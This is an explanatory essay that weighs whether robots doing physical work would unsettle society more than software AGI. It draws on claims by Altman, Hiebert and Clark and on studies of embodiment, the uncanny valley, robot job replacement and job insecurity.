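# Would robots that do human work unsettle society more than software AGI?

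## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most public argument about automation has concerned AI software that writes, translates, calculates and produces computer code. Some technologists, commentators and business people expect robots that can drive, lift, carry and build to disrupt society more. They usually argue that people react more strongly to a machine with a body than to a program, and that the workers whom robots replace have fewer other ways to earn a living. Others think software will be more disruptive because it will reach more people sooner and already meets more resistance.

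### Robots, software and displacement

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors or another power source move the mechanism. A draft revision from ISO (2025) defines autonomy as the ability to perform a task based on sensing and the machine's current state, without a person stepping in. Members of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) use ISO's vocabulary to compile their statistics.

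A robot is a machine with a physical body that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy. This includes driverless taxis but not chatbots, which have no body, or mechanical arms that a person steers remotely, which ISO classes only as "robotic devices".

An industrial robot is a programmable arm with several joints, usually bolted to the floor, that welds, paints or lifts in places such as car plants. Engineers can reprogram it for a different job, unlike a machine built to repeat one motion. A humanoid robot has a body, head and limbs in a roughly human shape, and its makers intend it to work in places and with tools made for people. Stairs, door handles and shelves all suit the human body, so in principle a humanoid could start work without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Several humanoids outran human competitors at the 2026 Beijing half-marathon (Key, 2026), but Sartor,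 Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, judge that humanoids have yet to show they can do meaningful work with their hands.

Software AI works only through computers and has no body of its own. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, commonly means AI as broadly capable as a person, but researchers disagree about how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and divides that into ten mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and reading. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, to measure the mind and not the equipment attached to it, and cautions that its score does not directly predict automation. For questions about work, it is more useful to define software AGI more narrowly, as software AI that can do most of the thinking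 work people do at a computer.

Robotics has a similar goal, "physical AGI", which *Physical AI* (2026) defines as a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that solves unfamiliar problems about as well as capable people do. That goal has not been reached, but the claim about robots does not depend on it, since many narrow machines, each good at one job, could also take over much human work.

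Displacement is the loss of a worker's job or tasks to a machine or program. Economists more often measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a given technology could do, and the two are easily confused. *What work can robots do?* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, shows how much they can differ. It estimated that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings. Robots were cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of all job tasks.

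### Three versions of the claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who made it in May 2025 on *The Circuit with Emily Chang* (Bloomberg's *Inside Stargate with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He was fairly calm about jobs in general, saying that AI would remove some, change many and create others, as earlier technology had, though faster. Other outlets picked up his remark about humanoid robots, which he thought the world was not ready for. In the longest quotation, printed by the financial site Barchart, he said, "I don't think the world has had the humanoid robots moment yet." He expected that moment fairly soon, and expected it to bring a "visceral" recognition that machines would do many of the things people used to do. Loreto (2025), in *Sam Altman on humanoid robots*, quotes him describing a walk down a street while "like seven robots" go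 past, which he said would "feel very sci-fi".

None of these quotations compares robots with software AGI. Barchart's writer supplied the comparison by reporting that Altman expected robots to have "a much greater impact". *Humanoid Robots Are Coming And They Will Take Over Jobs* (Kanchwala, 2025) sets a warning about unprecedented job displacement from "Physical AI" beside the interview, but Altman's remark about speed concerned technology and jobs in general. He made the fairly modest claim that seeing robots at work will make automation feel real to people in a way that it has not yet. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI will "definitely" make humanoid robots, according to an August 2026 TIME interview described in Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*.

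Kyle Hiebert, a political risk analyst, goes much further in *The Robot Revolution Will Trigger New Fault Lines for Democracies*. He predicts that the public will react to intelligent robots in a "far more visceral" way than to AI software, because robots have bodies and people readily see human qualities in them. Some groups will want rights for robots and others will want to ban them. He also expects problems beyond job loss. An ageing country might sensibly use robots to care for the old, but many voters will be horrified, candidates will campaign against the idea, and health reform will stall. An autonomous weapon that kills civilians by mistake could turn the public against military spending. If robots fill the jobs that migrants now hold, poorer countries could lose part of the money that migrants send home, which totalled about $685 billion in 2024. Hiebert expects these conflicts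 to produce a new populism, with some people finding a sense of purpose in attacking robots. He considers democracies more vulnerable than authoritarian states because power is more widely shared in a democracy and new technology worsens existing disputes.

Hiebert supports the forecast with incidents rather than measurements. In 2015 someone in Philadelphia beheaded HitchBOT, a harmless hitchhiking robot that Canadian researchers had built to test public reactions. More recently, people have burned Waymo's driverless taxis and vandalised Tesla dealerships. Of these targets, only the taxis do work that people were paid to do. Some of Hiebert's mechanisms also don't require a body, since Hiebert notes that chatbots already stand in for intimate relationships.

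The third version comes from Bob Clark, founder of the large American construction firm Clayco, in *We must not risk making robots too human. This is why* (Clark, 2026). Clark does not object to robots in general. Clark remembers the arrival of laser screeds, machines that level wet concrete faster and more exactly than any crew. Workers stepped aside, some jobs disappeared, and "there was no uprising", though the longer history of machine-breaking complicates that recollection. Clark thinks workers accepted those machines because they stayed in the background and did not imitate people. In Clark's view, a machine with a face, a voice and human mannerisms feels like a rival in a way that a welding arm does not, and this shifts the argument from efficiency to dignity. Clark adds that people who feel ignored or replaced look for symbols, and that humanlike robots make a general anxiety visible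 and personal.

That last step changes the claim more than Clark acknowledges. Much of the anxiety Clark describes already exists and comes from AI in general. If humanoids become the symbol of that anxiety, part of any backlash against robots will be a reaction to software.

These versions of the claim lead to different conclusions about driverless taxis, which have bodies and take drivers' work but have no faces. Hiebert counts the burning of Waymo taxis as an early sign of the backlash, while Clark names Waymo among the machines that improve life without challenging anybody's identity. If Clark is right, manufacturers can avoid most of the trouble by making robots look less human, but if Hiebert is right, that will help only a little. The difference matters because many working robots will look nothing like people. Key describes forklifts with no seat or steering wheel that shelve the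 beer at Cooper's Brewery in Adelaide. On Clark's account, such machines could replace a whole warehouse workforce without causing much anger.

### What "unsettle" can mean

Altman, Hiebert and Clark also predict different kinds of disturbance. Robots might unsettle people's feelings, by frightening, disgusting, humiliating or fascinating them. They might unsettle livelihoods, by taking jobs and lowering wages, or politics, through strikes, bans, elections and violence. Altman's remark is mainly about feelings. Clark starts with feelings and expects them to turn into organised opposition, while Hiebert is interested in politics from the beginning. None of them estimates how many people would lose work.

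Robots could easily unsettle society more than software in one way and less in another. A few dozen humanoids on a shopping street might disturb thousands of passers-by without putting anyone out of work. Software that takes over a call centre might end hundreds of jobs but give news cameras nothing to film. Political effects don't depend only on the number of workers affected, because a small workforce with a strong union can stop a port or a car plant, while a far larger number of freelance translators working alone at home could disrupt little by striking.

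### The argument in four premises

With those meanings apart, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Emotion: people react more strongly to a machine with a body than to a program of similar consequence.
2. Options: the workers whom robots displace have fewer alternatives than the workers whom software displaces.
3. Blame: people who lose work, or fear losing it, turn their anger on the machines.
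4. Pace: robots spread fast enough, and into enough workplaces, to matter.

If the emotion premise is false, robots are one more kind of automation and the claim has to rest on economics alone. Clark's version would then fail, and little of Altman's would remain. The feelings also have to be hostile, since strong feelings can be warm, and the premise's defenders sometimes miss this. In Japan, according to IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), people regard robots as companions more than as tools, and schools, shops and homes for the elderly use them. Hiebert also expects excitement alongside the fear.

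If the options premise is false, a displaced truck driver is no worse placed than a displaced accountant, and there is no special reason to expect robots to damage livelihoods more than software would, though they could still frighten people. The first evidence gives the premise some support. Sartor and colleagues scored 774 American occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what robotics aims to deliver, and found higher exposure in jobs with lower pay and lower educational requirements. Generative AI does not show this pattern. Pile-driver operators ranked first and university teachers of foreign languages last. The ranking does not divide neatly between poor and rich, though, since airline pilots were in the top twenty and telemarketers, who are not a privileged group, were third from the bottom. The premise also depends on more than low pay. It depends on adaptive capacity,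 meaning how well a displaced worker could recover, which varies with savings, age, transferable skills and local job openings.

The blame premise differs in that the claim can partly hold without it. If people who lost work to robots blamed immigrants, foreign competitors or the government, there would be no uprising against machines, so Clark's forecast and the most dramatic part of Hiebert's would be wrong. Politics could still suffer, perhaps badly, and voters and politicians would argue about the wrong cause. People can also make the opposite mistake, as in Clark's remark about symbols, and punish a visible robot for a loss that software caused.

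Most of the argument depends on robots spreading quickly, although it would take far fewer robots to disturb people than to threaten their livelihoods. Altman's seven robots on a street might be enough to shock a passer-by. To shake a labour market, robots must be cheaper than people across a wide range of tasks, and Anthropic calculates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the share of tasks in which robots are cost-competitive will take 40 years to reach 10%. At that pace, many workers could retire from a trade before it disappears. Prices might fall faster, above all if better AI makes robots quick to set up and able to move between tasks. But if useful general-purpose robots need something close to software AGI to control them, they will arrive in a society that software has already changed, and it will be hard to tell which of the two unsettled it.

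### The rival view

The case that software would unsettle society more starts with how much work it can affect. On Anthropic's figures, physical tasks take up a little under half of American working time, so most working time goes to tasks that even a perfect robot body could not do. A company can also give a new program to every employee in an afternoon, on computers it already owns, while somebody has to build, deliver, install and repair each robot. If robots displaced a tenth as many people as software did, each job loss would have to cause ten times the disturbance for the total to be equal. The people most exposed to software are also well placed to make trouble. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that they are more likely to be older, female, better educated and better paid. In the United States, older and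 better-educated people vote at higher rates, and educated professionals staff the newspapers, courts and legislatures. A society can neglect a declining mill town for decades, but it will find it much harder to neglect its lawyers, civil servants and journalists, many of whom took on debt for qualifications that were supposed to protect them.

As of early 2026, the weak point of this case was the step from exposure to AI to job loss. Anthropic measured exposure using both what AI models can do and records of how people use them, which is closer to practice than a list of theoretical abilities. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though Fortune (2026) took the study as a warning that AI tools could make "whole swathes of work" obsolete.

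## Do people react more strongly to a machine with a body than to a program?

Altman and Hiebert both predict a "visceral" response to robots. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested a small version of that prediction by having people interact with a robot and with a voice or an on-screen figure, then asking how each made them feel. These experiments don't threaten anyone's job, so they can isolate the effect of the robot's body.

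Some research on how people react to machines does not compare robots with programs. In their handbook chapter *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues consider the body important to how people treat robots and AI, but they often group the two together as "machines". A finding about machines in general cannot show whether having a body made a difference.

### The same agent with and without a body

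Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, asked people to move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. When it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request, kept further away from it, and found the encounter more positive. The distance could have meant respect or wariness, but the more positive reaction makes fear an unlikely explanation.

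*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments and found that robots in the room persuaded people more, and made a better impression, than the same robots on video or animated equivalents. People responded alike to a real robot and a virtual character when both were shown on a screen, so the difference came from sharing a space with the machine. If Li is right, a clip of a humanoid on a phone should affect people about as much as a cartoon, and the shock Altman expects would come only once people share pavements and shops with robots. Li tallied the direction of the effects and not their size, so the review doesn't show how much difference presence makes.

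Later findings are mostly similar. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, covers an experiment in which children felt more empathy for a robot than for its on-screen double, and another in which people learned more from a robot tutor than from a voice or a virtual character. In a third study it covers, the body made no difference to how attractive or involving children found the agent, and they enjoyed the robot more only when it gestured. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes field tests of a remotely operated android, in which many participants rated the experience favorably compared with a video call. They were partly reacting to the human operator, so the result is weak evidence about autonomous machines.

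People sometimes find a robot less helpful than a program. *Botson* (2026) describes a small test of a low-cost robot and a voice-only assistant, both running on GPT-4o. People rated the voice-only assistant more helpful, by 4.33 to 2.83, and on average trusted neither more. They said the conversation flowed better without the robot, largely because the assistant's voice sounded more natural.

The most detailed recent comparison is *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (Markelius, Doğan and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 31 disabled students at Cambridge University asked about lecture recordings and talked through a personal problem, for about five minutes at a time. They did this with Pepper, a roughly human-shaped robot 120 centimetres tall, and with an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker running the same GPT-4 program. On five-point scales, they rated the robot 1.21 points higher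 than the speaker for disturbance, which combines how weird, creepy, uncanny and scary a machine seems. They rated it 2.25 points higher for sociability, which combines warm, likeable, trustworthy and friendly. The body therefore made the machine more disturbing, but increased its sociability by nearly twice as much. Students also felt that the robot understood their disability better. There was no reliable difference in agency, meaning how rational, self-reliant and intelligent each machine seemed.

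These figures are less reliable than they seem. The statistical model adjusts for each type of disability, and every student reported at least one, so the 1.21 is a baseline that describes no student in the sample. After adjustment, the robot scores about half a point higher than the speaker on disturbance for a student whose only condition was autism, and about two points higher for a student with only a long-term mental health condition. The two students with mobility difficulties found the speaker more disturbing. The robot's average disturbance score was 3.6 out of 5, not far above the midpoint. The machines also had different voices, and one student called the speaker's monotonous, so some of the gap may come from the voice rather than the body.

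Students rated the speaker less private than looking up the same information on a laptop, while their privacy ratings for the robot and the laptop did not differ reliably. Markelius and colleagues suspect this is because people have heard more about the privacy risks of commercial voice assistants. People can evidently be uneasy about software without finding it creepy.

### Having a body and looking human

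Pepper looks only loosely like a person, and the best-known theory of how people feel about robots predicts the most discomfort with machines that look much more human. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a machine as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human and the warmth gives way to a cold, eerie feeling. The warmth returns only when people can no longer tell the machine from a human being. Mori called this dip in warmth the uncanny valley. He also expected movement to deepen it, so that a moving android would disturb people more than a still one.

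Mori based the curve on personal experience and conjecture, as Mara, Appel and Gnambs point out in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (2022), and systematic tests came much later. Two meta-analyses from 2022 seem to conflict. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, combined 72 studies and found a large uncanny valley effect of about one standard deviation. Mara and colleagues combined 49 studies with 3,556 participants and found that people liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to medium. They could not say whether liking then fell, because too few studies had used very humanlike robots.

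Diel and colleagues included computer-generated characters, portraits that blend gradually into one another, and photographs of faces with distorted features, which produced the largest effect of all, whereas Mara and colleagues included only real robots or close reproductions, photographs and videos of them. An earlier review helps to explain the difference. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found very little support for the idea that any increase in human likeness leads to a valley, but they did find support where features clashed, such as human eyes in an artificial face. Strait and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, showed 72 people pictures of 60 robots and humans and found a clear valley among existing humanoid designs, so the effect is not confined to doctored photographs.

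Mori's idea has held up well for nearly human faces with something wrong, but poorly as a general law about robots. This weakens Clark's prediction that a face, a voice and human mannerisms will make robots intolerable. The evidence of eeriness comes mainly from androids with silicone skin and realistic eyes. Most people seem to like a plainly mechanical robot better when it has a somewhat human form.

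The uncanny valley also applies to things without bodies. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared nine groups of theories about the effect by asking 136 people to rate ten kinds of stimuli for eeriness and coldness. The results favoured an explanation based on configural processing, in which people take in how a familiar thing's parts are arranged and notice when the arrangement is off. If that is the mechanism, an AI-generated face on a screen can be as uncanny as a robot's rubber face.

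### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike face makes a machine unnerving because it hints at feelings people don't expect a machine to have. People judge minds on two scales: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Most people attribute some agency to machines but hardly any experience.

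In one experiment, 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of the robot Kaspar. Half saw its humanlike face, and half saw it from behind, with its wiring exposed. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5, unease averaged 1.77 among those who saw the face and 1.32 among the others, so both averages were closer to "not at all" than to the middle of the scale. Those who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, which explained part of their unease. Beliefs about its agency explained none.

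In the second experiment, 45 people read a description of a supercomputer instead of a robot. Those who read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions rated their unease at 3.27. Those who read that it could plan ahead and control itself rated theirs at 1.36, hardly more than the 1.22 for an ordinary, very powerful computer. In a third experiment, people found a man who could feel nothing creepier than a man who could not make plans.

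A machine does not need a body to unnerve people. People reacted far more strongly to a written description of a supercomputer with feelings than to a film of a robot with a face, though the groups and tasks differed, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. Gray and Wegner suggested that a chatbot good at conveying emotion might have the same effect, and such chatbots are now common.

Later research has supported part of this account. In four online experiments with written descriptions, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found that robots that could feel seemed eerier than robots that could plan. But robots that could plan still seemed eerier than robots that were mere tools, so agency contributes more to eeriness than Gray and Wegner's results implied. In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues contrast Gray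 and Wegner's account with a rival explanation, that people first take an android for a person and then stop seeing it as having a mind. Gray and Wegner themselves noted that monkeys also show an uncanny valley, so beliefs about minds are probably not always the cause.

### Robots that pass for people

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less comfortable with a supposed robot than with a human even when the two looked identical, whereas on Mori's curve the discomfort ends once a robot looks perfectly human. Online participants saw photographs of real people, and some were told that the photographs showed advanced humanoid robots. Average comfort was 7.01 out of 10 when participants thought they were looking at a human and 5.67 when they thought the same picture showed a robot. Photographs of today's not-quite-human robots scored 4.30.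 The gap was wider when the figure was said to work in a pharmacy, with scores of 9.11 for the human, 5.35 for the supposed robot and 3.92 for a real android.

The term "anti-robot speciesism" comes from an analogy with the way people rank their own species above animals. Participants gave the pharmacy robot 1.68 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, and the human 8.60. In another experiment, people rated a shop assistant they believed was human, then learned it was a robot and lowered their ratings to about the level of a robot they had known about from the start. But about a third of participants scored low on a questionnaire about the moral standing of robots, and they rated the human and the openly declared robot alike.

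One experiment is hard to reconcile with Gray and Wegner's account. De Freitas and colleagues had participants watch a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with a robot shop assistant (5.11 against 3.88) and more interested in a robot companion (3.50 against 1.87). They also felt more strongly that such robots blurred the line between humans and machines, so comfort and threat rose together, much as charm and creepiness did with Pepper.

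These experiments used imaginary robots, and none of them included a program without a body, so they are limited evidence about reactions to robots in particular. De Freitas and colleagues also describe "AI aversion", people's frequent preference for humans over AI, which sets in when they learn they are talking to a chatbot. Some of the hostility that looks like a reaction to robots may therefore be a reaction to anything artificial that does a person's job.

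### Dubai and Osaka

Larger groups of ordinary people have been more welcoming. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector*, surveyed 1,001 residents of Dubai about "cybernetic avatars", robots or digital figures that act partly on their own and partly under a human operator's control. Of these residents, 67.3% agreed that physical robots should serve customers in an ideal future Dubai, and 56.9% said the same of digital avatars. This is the most direct large comparison of robots with on-screen equivalents, and the robots won. The survey also asked what service robots should look like:

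| Appearance | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Clearly robotic, strongly human in shape | 61.1% |
| Cartoon-like | 53.3% |
| Ultra-realistic android | 50.4% |
| Clearly robotic, only slightly human in shape | 42.6% |
| Part human-looking, part robotic | 41.2% |
| Animal-like | 39.0% |

Respondents preferred a robot that had a human form but was obviously a robot, and they were cool towards the hybrid, as research on clashing features would predict. Some who rejected androids described the uncanny valley without naming it, and one compared the experience to talking with a dead person. Others objected on religious grounds or because robots would take jobs. Animals scored low, but reactions to them depend on the job. Blair, in *The Psychology Behind Our Feelings About Robots*, notes that people in Japan and much of Europe love Paro, a robot seal that comforts patients, but few would want a seal behind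 the desk at a bank.

For respondents in Dubai, where a robot was used mattered more than its shape. Three-quarters accepted robots in shopping malls, but only 37.4% did in hospitals and clinics. They split almost evenly on nursing homes, with 32.3% in favour, 31.2% against and the rest neutral. Hiebert expects voters to be horrified by robots that care for the old, but the Dubai respondents were closer to undecided.

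In the Dubai survey, 85% of respondents already had a positive view of robots. The survey company recruited roughly equal numbers from six communities, so the totals do not represent the city's population. Respondents judged still pictures, and the questions asked them to imagine an ideal society.

*Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (El Hafi, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) reports on questionnaires from Avatar Land, a public event in Osaka in September 2024. In one exhibit, a visitor lay in bed and pointed at an object, and three robots worked together to fetch it. One had an arm, two carried shelves, and none looked human. Of the 333 respondents who tried this exhibit, 74.7% said they were very likely to use such machines in daily life or would do so under the right conditions. Eight people (2.4%) did not want to use them, and their most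 common complaint was that the robots were hard to use. Apparently people can accept a robot with no human features because it is useful.

The Osaka figures are biased in the robots' favor, though. The respondents had chosen to visit and to fill in a form, and El Hafi and colleagues estimate that perhaps ten times as many visitors left without filling one in. The team had also loaded the instructions and the positions of the objects in advance so that the demonstration would run smoothly. Hiroshi Ishiguro, who designs androids, co-authored both the Dubai and the Osaka studies.

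### After the first meeting

Nearly all of these reactions are first impressions. Gray and Wegner's participants watched Kaspar for 12 seconds, and only five of the 31 Cambridge students had met a social robot before. Novelty can exaggerate delight as easily as alarm, so it is hard to predict how reactions will change with familiarity. Blair reports that Tatsuya Nomura, who studies attitudes to robots in different cultures, thinks fear fades with use, as it did with the telephone. But after an hour with the machines, the Cambridge students were more apprehensive about using robots to help disabled students, and they thought such a robot would be less useful to them.

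An hour is still too short to show whether people get used to robots at work, which would take months or years. The people in these studies also chose to meet the machines, mostly for conversation or a demonstration. Unlike a student who finds Pepper creepy, a warehouse worker who feels the same about a robot has to work beside it again the next day.

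## Is losing a job to a robot felt differently from losing it to software or to another person?

Workers who may lose their jobs to a robot may see it differently from the students who talked to Pepper and the people who watched Kaspar, who had nothing to lose by meeting one. Gray and colleagues divide the fear of replacement into two kinds of threat, a distinction they take from a theory about conflict between groups of people. A realistic threat endangers safety, income or power, and a symbolic threat endangers identity and values. Losing a job can involve both, since the worker loses income and may also conclude that someone or something else is better at the work.

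### Losing out to a machine or to a person

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports 11 studies with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In the basic design, described in Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), a firm has to cut costs and can replace its staff with either new employees or robots. Some participants judged the choice as outsiders, and others imagined losing their own jobs. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the outsiders wanted other people to take over, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs. Big Think gives similar figures, 62% and 37%, for a study with 300 people.

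The researchers then asked 251 people how strongly they would feel emotions such as anger and sadness if a robot or a new employee took a job. People felt worse about robots than about new employees when the jobs belonged to others, but worse about a new employee when the job was their own.

Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by social comparison. People compare themselves with other people far more than with machines, so being replaced by a person hurts their self-worth more. In later studies, participants rated a robot replacement as less threatening to their identity than a human one. TUM's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers worked, reports two more results that support this explanation. People who had recently become unemployed showed the same pattern. The threat to self-worth was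 also smaller when the replacement was a person who relied on technology such as AI, perhaps because the newcomer's advantage then seemed less personal.

Losing a job to a robot made people more pessimistic about their economic future than losing it to another person. A worker who loses out to a colleague can hope to do better next time, but participants realised that a robot's advantage might be permanent and their skills obsolete, according to Rotterdam School of Management. Most still preferred to be replaced by a robot, because when they thought about their own job, self-worth mattered more to them than this longer-term worry.

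These findings complicate the idea that people will rise up against the machines that replace them. The strongest objection to robots came from people who imagined somebody else losing a job. Bystanders greatly outnumber displaced workers, so their disapproval could still matter politically, but they have less reason to strike. Fuchs thought it "conceivable" that employee representatives would respond more weakly to automation than to outsourcing, but this was speculation. The experiments offered only a choice between two ways of losing a job, so people who would rather lose a job to a robot than to another person may still be furious about losing it.

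The studies also don't show that losing a job to a robot feels different from losing it to software. Granulo and colleagues report a smaller threat to self-worth from "machines, robots or software" as a single group, and they mainly compare machines with people. The result with AI-assisted colleagues suggests that the effect does not depend on the machine having a body.

Software can still damage a person's sense of identity. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats the expectation of losing a role to AI as an identity threat, because employees foresee losing the tasks and contacts through which they express who they are at work. This is compatible with Granulo's result, because a translator may feel that AI has taken away a vocation but would feel even worse if the agency had hired a better translator instead.

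### Robots with and without a job to take

Job insecurity is a worker's sense that their job is under threat, whether or not it is. The fullest evidence that robots increase it comes from *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which combined public records, two experiments and a workplace diary study.

The public records covered 185 American metropolitan areas from 2010 to 2015. Robot density ranged from 0.1 industrial robots per thousand workers in Anchorage, Alaska, to 19.5 in South Bend, Indiana. In areas with more robots, people searched Google more often for job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed, even after the researchers allowed for unemployment. But robot density explained only about 5% of the variation in searches, and people visit job sites to find better work as well as to escape a threatened job. Most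 industrial robots are inside factories, where few of the people searching would have seen them. Robot density was not linked to the unemployment rate, and Yam and colleagues suggest that job insecurity may have had little to do with actual job losses.

The experiment in Singapore is better evidence. Yam and colleagues recruited 343 working parents of university students and gave each one of three articles. One described robots at work, including cleaning robots that could sing and rap and a robot that helped airport passengers choose wine. Another described SpotMini, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as a possible toy or entertainment product. The third covered Singapore's work culture and did not mention robots.

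On a five-point scale, job insecurity averaged 3.64 among those who read about robots at work, compared with 3.12 both among those who read about SpotMini and among those who read nothing about robots. When the researchers later asked participants which of five online services interested them most, 36 people in the robots-at-work group chose career services, compared with 19 in each of the other groups.

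The SpotMini article was by far the creepier of the two about robots. It called the machine "faintly terrifying", mentioned its "creepy grabber arm" and joked about the uncanny valley, while the article about cleaning robots was cheerful. Yet only the article about cleaning robots made people worry about their jobs, so how creepy a robot is seems to be separate from how insecure it makes workers feel. The articles differed in other ways too: one SpotMini collapsed during a demonstration, which may have reassured readers. The experiment also had no article about software at work, and a story about a program that answers airport passengers' questions might have raised insecurity just as much.

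In India, Yam and colleagues surveyed 118 engineers at a large car manufacturer before, during and at the end of each day for ten working days. Engineers felt less secure by midday on days when they relied more on robots, and greater insecurity went with more burnout and more rudeness to colleagues by the end of the day. The paper's title emphasises that chain, but its tables also include a larger effect in the opposite direction. Separately from insecurity, more robot use went with less burnout and less rudeness (coefficients of −0.12 and −0.11), while the path through insecurity added only 0.04 to each. On balance, the engineers were slightly less burnt out and less rude on days when they used robots more, and they thought they had done better work. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that robot use has competing effects.

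This is also a poor test of whether a robot's body matters, because the engineers were asked how far robots had automated or assisted the day's decision-making, problem-solving, learning and reasoning. These are mental tasks, and the plant's robots came with sensors, data analysis and machine learning. An engineer who used only a good scheduling program could have given much the same answers about it.

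The last experiment involved 400 full-time employees recruited online. Those who read the article about robots at work scored 3.75 for job insecurity, against 2.93 for those who read an article without robots. Half of each group had also done a self-affirmation exercise, writing a few sentences about why their most important value, such as family or a sense of humour, mattered to them. The exercise reduced average insecurity from 4.24 to 3.31 among people who had read about robots and made little difference to the others.

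That result seems to conflict with advice Fuchs drew from the earlier studies, that people who lose a job to a robot need new skills more than a boost to their self-esteem. Both can be right, because Granulo and colleagues compared robots with human rivals, whereas Yam and colleagues compared robots with no threat. A robot may hurt a worker's self-worth less than a human rival would and still hurt it enough for a reminder of other strengths to help. Either way, the exercise changes how secure a job feels without giving the employer a reason to keep the worker.

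### Are robots more threatening than algorithms?

Yam and colleagues argue that robots threaten workers more than algorithms do, which is the closest any of this research comes to the claim that robots would unsettle society more than software AGI. Part of their argument is theoretical. They say people see robots as able to act but unable to feel, a combination Yam and colleagues consider threatening, and see algorithms as less able to act because algorithms have no physical form. The rest comes from two pilot studies in the supplementary material, which linked job insecurity more strongly to robots than to other threats such as immigrants or algorithms. The article gives no figures for these pilots. Yam and colleagues call them "some evidence" and list the absence of algorithms from the main studies as a limitation.

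The theoretical part is weak. Yam and colleagues cite Gray and Wegner, whose participants were uneasy mainly about machines that seemed able to feel and hardly at all about a supercomputer that could plan. The assumption about algorithms is also dated. Yam and colleagues first submitted the paper in January 2020 and finished it a few months before ChatGPT appeared, when few workers had used a program that could hold a conversation or draft a report. The Cambridge students saw no reliable difference in agency between Pepper and the smart speaker.

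More recent research finds that software causes much the same insecurity. *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, a 2026 review, reports that people who are more aware that automation or AI might take their jobs consistently show more stress and lower well-being, often because they feel less secure. Yam and colleagues found the same first step, job insecurity, among the car engineers. Few researchers have measured robots and software with the same questions in the same workforce, so nobody yet knows which causes more insecurity.

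Surveys suggest that people fear whichever machine threatens their own kind of work. *Fear of robots at work* (2017) used a 2012 survey of 11,206 people in 20 European countries and traced fear of robots to economic self-interest. People were more afraid when robots were likelier to harm their economic position. In the survey for *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers said they were concerned that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The two surveys asked different questions fourteen years apart, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, the greater concern about AI among white-collar workers suggests that a machine's physical body is not the main source of job fears.

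In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), Armstrong, Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and found that more of them expected automation to improve their safety, pay and autonomy than to harm them. Amazon, which has a large stake in warehouse robots, sponsored the survey, although the researchers say they designed and ran it independently. Workers with less formal education were often more optimistic than graduates, which is surprising if robots mainly threaten people with few qualifications.

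Workers' views also varied by country. Those in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were the most positive about automation's effect on their wages and job security, while those in Australia, Britain and the United States were neutral or negative. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the first four countries have strong social safety nets. Granulo's participants worried about their economic future when a machine took their job. That worry should be smaller where losing a job does less financial harm, so the same robot could cause more distress in the United States than in Germany.

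### A rival with a face

Machines usually harm people's self-worth less than human rivals do, because people are less likely to compare themselves with machines. If they avoid the comparison because machines are so unlike them, they should compare themselves more with humanlike machines, which might then do more harm to their self-worth.

Wang, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Robot Anthropomorphism and Job Insecurity*, summarise seven studies of students, call-centre workers, nurses and members of online panels. The studies varied how human a robot seemed, from plain functional machines to robots with facial expressions and body movements. People felt less secure in their jobs when the robot seemed more human, because they saw it as a competitor and compared themselves with it. The effect was stronger among people who tend to see human qualities in machines, and weaker when the robot had a different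 role from the person or worked with them on a shared task.

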